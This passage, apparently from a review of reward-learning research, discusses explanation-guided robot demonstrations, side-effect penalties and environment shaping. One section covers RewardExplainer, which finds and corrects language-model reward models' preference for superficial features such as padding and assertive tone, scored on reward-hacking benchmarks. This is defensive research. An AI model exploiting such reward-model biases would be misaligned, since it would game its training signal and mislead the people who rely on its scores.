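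Twelve participants guided a real robot arm by hand under three conditions. In one, they heard only a request for a demonstration. In another, they first watched the robot carry out the task as it had learned it. In the third, they heard which feature the robot was uncertain about. All of them knew the robot's four goals: to hold the mug level, carry it low over the table, keep its distance from the laptop, and keep its distance from people.

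On a scale normalized by the range of possible rewards, the learned reward improved by 0.021 with the explanation. It got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after participants had watched the robot. The differences between the explanation and the other two conditions were statistically significant.

But the analysis used a special weighting in the explanation condition. It counted the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about the feature named in the explanation, and the original ones mainly as evidence about the other features. In the other two conditions, it weighted all demonstrations equally. Merker and colleagues therefore ran an ablation to test how much the special weighting contributed. Without it, the explanation condition scored −0.017, about the same as the other two. When all three conditions used it, the explanation condition still did best, but the differences were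 no longer significant.

The gain thus came largely from the weighting, and there is little sign that the new demonstrations were better. Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only when the robot has named a feature, because otherwise it has no information about what the teacher was attending to. This defense is reasonable, and it means that the explanation was useful partly because the learning program could use it to interpret the teacher's response.

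The demonstrations also showed that the wording was ambiguous. Some participants took uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible. The wording named a feature without giving a direction, an omission much like the missing sign in a saliency map. But participants who had only watched the robot often misjudged which feature was at fault, which supports explaining the reward instead of leaving people to infer it from behavior.

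Participants in this study didn't see any weights. They also never had to judge whether an explanation of the reward was right, because the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature. In REVEALE, by contrast, the tester has to spot the fault. Participants didn't report a lower workload with explanations, and only five of the twelve preferred them, the same number that preferred watching the robot.

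### Finding and fixing biases in language-model rewards

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a neural network that scores answers. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar cycle of explanation and correction to these networks, using written explanations instead of numbers. A second language model, the explainer, reads a question and two answers and describes the features that seem to have led the reward model to score one answer higher.

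Each description is tested with two rewrites. Another language model adds the described behavior to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. For example, when one question asked why cattle can fly, the proposed explanation was that the reward model favors answers that address the question directly before adding context. Adding a plain denial to the start of the lower-scoring answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, and removing the direct opening from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

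Changing the answer and reading the new score avoids some of the problems with attribution maps, but a rewrite can change more than one thing. The weaker answer had suggested that cattle have wings, so the new opening also made it more accurate, and the reward model may have responded to the improved accuracy.

He and colleagues then trained the explainer to favor descriptions that had passed both checks over ones that hadn't. For a reward model called FsfairX, the share of one explainer's descriptions that passed both checks rose from 32 to 48 percent. Across three reward models and three explainers, the share after training ranged from 38 to 48 percent, so more than half still failed at least one check.

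To correct a reward model, He and colleagues first picked out preferences that had little to do with quality, such as padding, polished wording and an assertive tone. They took pairs of answers that people had already ranked and rewrote the worse answer to include one of these behaviors. Training on the new pairs teaches the reward model to prefer the better answer anyway. As a control, they trained each reward model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. Both benchmarks in the table test whether superficial features mislead a model, and higher scores are better:

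| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary data | Corrective data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

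The corrective data produced the best result in every row, but on RewardHackBench ordinary data produced more than half of the gain for all three models. The explanations made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, adding four to five points beyond the control for FsfairX and RM-Mistral. Skywork, which started with the highest scores, hardly changed. On a test of general judging ability, the corrected models stayed within two points of their original scores.

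Unlike REVEALE, this method corrects the reward with new ranked examples and doesn't constrain the explanations. The new examples supply cases missing from the original data, which are easy to collect when they are text but dangerous to collect when they involve traffic.

The rewriting checks also cover less than a REVEALE tester does. They show whether an explanation describes the reward model correctly, but someone still has to decide whether the preference it describes is bad. He and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.5, to help filter the candidates. One of the six behaviors on the final list is giving precise ranges of uncertainty, which some users would want.

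## The authors' work on negative side effects and human feedback

Before REVEALE, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein studied negative side effects, the damage an agent causes while completing its assigned task. Their standard example is a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model covers everything it needs for the task, but not what happens to a rug when a box slides over it. The fastest route crosses the rug, so the robot dirties it.

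Side effects can occur even when the assigned objective is what people want. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give the example of self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls in the street. Engineers had programmed the cars to avoid obstacles, a sensible goal, but had not included the knowledge that the birds would move if a car edged forward. They added it later. A REVEALE tester would rightly approve a penalty for hitting a gull, but the cars would still stop for the birds.

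The rug example is less clear-cut. Someone who cares about the rug would want the reward to account for the dirt, so in a broad sense the robot's reward does depart from what people intended. The group treats the reward for moving the box as correct and adds a separate penalty for side effects.

### Learning a penalty within a limit

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, start with a robot that has no information about its side effects. The robot collects feedback on actions, trains a model to predict the penalty for each action in each state, and then computes a new policy. The task keeps priority because the robot minimizes the penalty only among policies that stay within the slack, which is the loss of task performance that the user allows in order to reduce side effects.

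Suppose the best route costs 10 units of time and the slack is 5. The robot may then use any plan that costs up to 15. Here are four routes with invented penalties:

| Route | Task cost | Penalty | Within the slack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the rug | 10 | 20 | yes |
| Over one corner | 13 | 5 | yes |
| Along the edge | 15 | 4 | yes |
| Around the rug | 16 | 0 | no |

The robot goes along the edge, although the corner route is two units faster and only slightly worse for the rug. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, acknowledge that the method will use all of the slack even for a tiny improvement. Minimizing a weighted sum of travel time and penalty would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how many minutes a clean rug is worth, and there would be no limit on the delay.

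A program can also calculate how much slack the robot needs to avoid side effects completely, by disabling every action that causes one and solving the task again. In the example, the lowest cost rises from 10 to 16, so the robot needs a slack of 6. If no route remains, as when the rug covers the whole floor, the side effect is unavoidable and the user has to choose the slack.

The planner enforces the limit one action at a time. In state s, it keeps an action a only if

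max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ

where Q₁(s, a) is the expected task reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, the maximum is over the available actions a′, δ is the slack and γ is the discount factor. With δ = 5 and the paper's γ of 0.95, one action can give up at most 0.25. This rule keeps the total loss within 5, but it is stricter than necessary. Taken literally, it could exclude the corner route if most of the detour came from a single turn.

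### How the kind of feedback biases the penalty

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein compared several kinds of feedback in two simulated grids. One was the box task, and in the other a car splashed water when it drove fast through puddles. A mild side effect had a penalty of 5 and a severe one, such as splashing a pedestrian, had a penalty of 10. Each kind of feedback left out something different:

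- **Exact penalties** for randomly chosen actions introduce no bias, but people can rarely supply such numbers.
- **Strict approval** rejects every action with a side effect, so the robot can't tell mild ones from severe ones.
- **Lenient approval** rejects only severe side effects, so the robot never learns about the mild ones.
- **Corrections** come from a person who watches the robot and replaces a bad action with an acceptable one. The robot then assumes that every other action in that state is unacceptable, though several may be fine.
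- **Demonstrations** show the whole task. Wherever the robot would have acted differently, it assumes that its own action causes a side effect, and it learns nothing about states the person didn't visit.
- **Exploration** lets the robot try actions in a simulator and observe the penalties, mostly close to its usual route.

Exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced side effects after 500 queries. Corrections needed few samples but constant supervision. Demonstrations didn't always help, even when there were more of them. When side effects were unavoidable, strict approval did worse because the robot had to choose the lesser harm without information about severity. Exploration worked well despite its narrow coverage, probably because the states near the usual route matter most for the task.

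The feedback in these experiments came from an idealized oracle, so the differences reflect the feedback formats and not human error. The researchers also made learning easier in the box task by giving the penalty model only two features, whether the robot was pushing the box and what surface it was on. If the model had also received the robot's position, it could have attributed the penalties to the location instead of the rug. The same ambiguity arises for REVEALE in WaterWorld. In the 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the opposite problem by removing the surface type from the robot's state. The robot then had no feature that could explain the penalties, and it performed worse.

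### Changing the room instead of the robot

A person can also protect the rug with a plastic sheet. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) turns this idea into an algorithm. The robot shares sample routes, and the person picks the change to the room that gives the largest reduction in damage after subtracting the cost of the change. The robot then plans again, and the person drops any change that stops it from completing its task within the slack. In a simulation with 24 possible changes, five sample routes were enough to find a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's policy.

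This works even if the robot has no concept of a rug or the rug covers the whole floor, but it requires someone who controls the environment and can predict the robot's behavior from a few routes. In a survey with 180 valid responses for each scenario, 74 percent said they were willing to lay a protective sheet for a household robot, and 92.5 percent said they were willing to fit a car with a pothole sensor. People may do less in practice than they say they would. The 2022 paper combines environment shaping with the penalty method and presents them as complementary.

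### Judging actions and judging reasons

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a third way to deal with an incomplete reward. As Saisubramanian and colleagues describe it, the agent treats the written reward as a set of demonstrations and infers the intended reward from them. The written reward is therefore incomplete evidence of what its author wanted. If an engineer never thought about lava, the lack of a penalty for it is only weak evidence that lava is harmless. LavaLand, one of REVEALE's test worlds, comes from this work.

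| | Penalty method | REVEALE | Inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed correct | The model and reward for the task | The rankings and the tester's answers | The written reward, but only as a clue |
| Learned | A separate penalty | The whole reward function | The intended reward function |
| What people judge | Mostly actions | Reasons for a score | Nothing beyond writing the reward |
| When correction happens | After deployment | Before deployment | When the agent infers the intended reward, before it plans |

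The methods differ in timing because they are meant for different kinds of harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the penalty method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, because the method puts the task first. They argue that changing the main reward of a deployed system would require taking it out of service for new safety tests, whereas adding a separate penalty leaves the tested part unchanged. Mahmud and colleagues are concerned with cases like the lone dog, where waiting for the car to make a mistake would be dangerous.

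People can judge an action more easily than a reason, but judging an action gives the robot less information. If someone rejects a push across the rug, the robot can't tell whether the surface or the location was the problem. An explanation of the learned penalty could show which of the two the penalty was based on, so the methods could be combined by using REVEALE to check the penalty as well as the task reward.

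In their 2024 symposium paper, Mahmud and colleagues move toward such a combination. They propose that the tester judge both the agent's behavior and its explanation, and that the agent collect feedback on both if either one fails. The tester can be an automated function that compares explanations with a similarity measure. But a function that includes the correct explanation already contains much of the intended reward, which is fine in a simulation but unavailable in practice. They also plan to provide the guarantees for imperfect testers and to use large language models to produce explanations in natural language. The paper reports only the results of the original REVEALE experiments.

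### Choosing what to ask

REVEALE draws its test states at random or lets the tester choose them. In 2023, Mahmud and colleagues named automatic selection as a next step. In *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, Anand and colleagues (2026) worked on the same problem for negative side effects. Their program chooses both the states to ask about and the format of the question.

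The program groups similar states into clusters and requests feedback on a few from each. It compares the feedback with its model's predictions and, in the next round, requests more feedback on clusters with larger errors. To choose a feedback format, it multiplies the expected information by the probability that the person will answer and divides by the effort required. Rarely used formats get a bonus.

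The measure of error can miss mistakes about which actions have side effects. For each state, the program calculates what share of the actions have no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, and compares the predicted shares with those in the feedback. If the model predicts that all four actions are safe and the person marks one as severe, the shares differ and the measured error is above zero. But if the model predicts that the wrong action is severe, the shares are identical and the measured error is zero. The program can also use this measure to decide when to stop asking for feedback, so it could stop too early.

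In three simulated worlds, the adaptive method's penalties were similar to or lower than those of the alternatives, which included always using the least demanding format and asking about random states. With the stopping rule, it used fewer than 400 queries and performed about as well as it did with a fixed budget of 400. In a pilot with 12 people and a simulated agent, participants reported that the program asked intelligent questions about critical states.

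The main study had 30 participants, who taught a real robot arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box without hitting fragile objects. Each participant tried four methods:

| Method | Average penalty | Workload (1–7) | Perceived competence (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive states and formats | 3.83 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Earlier method that adapts the format to the person's reliability | 5.00 | 2.64 | 6.68 |
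| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Adaptive formats, random states | 11.55 | 2.26 | 5.88 |

Choosing the states mattered a great deal, since random states tripled the penalty. The adaptive method's advantage over the earlier method is much less certain, because the gap of 1.17 is smaller than the adaptive method's standard error of 1.21, and Anand and colleagues report no significance test for the penalties. They conclude that adaptive selection reduces workload, but the only significant difference between two methods was that random states were less work than the earlier method. Participants gave the adaptive method an average of 3.14 on a seven-point scale, below the midpoint, when asked whether the robot's questions matched their own view of which states were important.

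A similar way of choosing states could help REVEALE with non-linear rewards, whose explanations change from state to state. For example, the agent could pick the states where the explanations for its remaining candidate rewards differ most.

Participants in the study approved actions, picked the safer of two, corrected the robot or guided its arm. None assessed a list of feature weights, so the study doesn't show whether people can judge explanations, as a REVEALE tester has to.

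In 2023, Mahmud and colleagues also named causal explanations as a next step, and members of the group have since developed them for a different purpose. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) built a causal model of the calculation that produces an agent's policy and used it to find which variables caused a particular action. Participants in a user study preferred these explanations to those from existing methods, but this doesn't show that people can use them to find a fault. The paper's stated contributions are about generating and evaluating explanations, not correcting a reward.

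Causal explanations could still expose errors that REVEALE can't, because they can refer to any part of the agent's decision model, including its assumptions about how the world responds to its actions. For example, if a car is stuck behind a gull, an explanation might show that it stopped because its model predicted the bird would stay put. A tester could then correct that prediction without changing the reward.
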